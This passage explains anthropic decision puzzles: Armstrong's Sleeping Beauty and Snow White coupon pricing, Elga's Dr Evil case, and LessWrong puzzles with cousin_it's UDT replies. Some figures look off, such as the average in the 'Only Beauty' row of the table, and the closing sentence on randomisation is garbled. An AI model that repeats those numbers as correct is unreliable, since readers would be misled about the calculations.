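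Armstrong applies it to a version of Sleeping Beauty in which the two possible people are Beauty and Snow White, who are identical except for their names. If a fair coin lands heads, only one of them exists, and it is equally likely to be either. If it lands tails, both exist. Everyone who exists may buy a coupon that pays £1 on tails. Suppose the price is 60p. Buying gains or loses Beauty the following amounts, in pence, depending on what she values:

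| What Beauty values | Heads, Beauty exists | Heads, Snow White exists | Tails | Average | Highest price worth paying |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The total for everyone | −60 | −60 | +80 | +10 | 67p |
| The average for those who exist | −60 | −60 | +40 | −10 | 50p |
| Only Beauty | −60 | 0 | +40 | +5 | 67p |
| Herself on tails, and whoever exists on heads | −60 | −60 | +40 | −10 | 50p |

The last two rows describe two kinds of selfishness. In one, Beauty identifies with a particular body. In the other, she identifies with anyone who has her psychology, except that on tails she cares about only one of the two. The limit of 67p is the price a thirder would usually consider fair, and 50p is the halfer's price, but here the difference comes from values, not beliefs.

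The most Beauty should pay for a coupon can also change with the number of bystanders. If she values the average for everyone alive, including ten people who aren't offered a coupon, she should pay up to about 65p. With more bystanders, the limit approaches 67p. Armstrong's results for selfish agents are less secure than the others because they require an extra principle that a causal decision theorist might reject. Armstrong also suspects that selfishness isn't a stable concept, since some agents would have a reason to change their definition of it.

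Values make an even bigger difference in the Dr Evil case. Suppose he chooses a policy before the philosophers create the duplicate. If he cares only about the original, refusing to surrender is worth 10, so he should refuse. If he cares equally about the duplicate, refusing is worth 10 − 100 = −90, so he should surrender. The policy of refusing harms the duplicate, who has to follow it for the original's benefit. After reading the message, a selfish Dr Evil who thinks he is equally likely to be the original or the duplicate will want to abandon that policy.

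Elga is uneasy about another consequence of equal credence. Dr Evil could protect himself in advance by installing hundreds of brains that share his experiences and will be tortured if they surrender. He would then think he was probably one of those brains, so he would refuse to surrender. The philosophers could respond with thousands of brains of their own, and Dr Evil could then install millions. If he cares only about the original and chooses his policy in advance, none of these brains affects his choice.

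In a puzzle from LessWrong, whether the copies exist depends on the agent's choice. An evil genie offers someone a choice between a perfect life and being pelted with eggs. If it predicts that the person will wish for the perfect life, it creates many near-copies who face the same choice, and the wish turns out badly for them. A selfish person who chooses the eggs knows they are the original, and so regrets not choosing the perfect life. But if they choose the perfect life, they are probably a copy and regret that choice too.

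The puzzle's author then gave a version with numbers. There are 100 people in separate rooms, and only the choice of the person in room 1 has any effect. Option A gives that person 100 and takes 10 from each of the others. Option B gives that person 50 and takes nothing from the others. If Omega predicts A or B, only room 1 is red, so a selfish person who sees red knows which room it is and chooses A. Now add option C, which takes 1,000 from everyone. If Omega predicts C, it makes every room red and gives everyone the same memories. If the agent must count everyone who might see red under some available policy, it should now switch to B. That would be strange, because adding an option nobody would choose would change the decision between A and B.

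cousin_it replied that option C makes no difference under UDT. The agent first needs to settle how much it cares about each person, and can then compare the policies. If it cares about everyone equally, A is worth 100 − 990 = −890 and B is worth 50. If it cares only about the person in room 1, A is better. If it gives each of the others a weight of w, A is better when

100 − 990w > 50,

that is, when w is below about 5%. This answer separates two questions that the word "copy" runs together: whose acts go with the agent's, and whose welfare it values. UDT doesn't determine the weights, so it can't tell a selfish agent how much a near-copy should matter.

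cousin_it also found a similar conflict that requires no predictor or amnesia. Ten people are asleep, and an experimenter wakes one at random. If this person presses button 1, they get a mild shock and everyone goes home. If they press button 2, they get a chocolate bar, and the experimenter wakes the other nine and offers each of them the same buttons. For these nine, button 1 does nothing and button 2 gives a shock. Nobody who wakes can tell whether they are the first. Suppose a shock is worth −1 and the chocolate 1. If everyone follows the policy "press 1", the total is −1, and if everyone follows "press 2", it is 1 − 9 = −8. cousin_it recommends button 1.

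Private randomisation does slightly better. If each person presses button 2 with probability q, the expected total is

2q − 1 − 9q²,

which is highest at q = 1/9, where it is about −0.89. But if the others use this policy, a selfish person who wakes is equally likely to be the first or one of the nine, counting by wakings. Pressing button 2 is then worth 0 on average and pressing button 1 is worth −0.5, so they will want to press 2. If everyone reasons selfishly and treats the others' choices as fixed, they have no reason to change only when q reaches 2/9. The expected total is then −1 again, so they lose everything they had gained by randomising.
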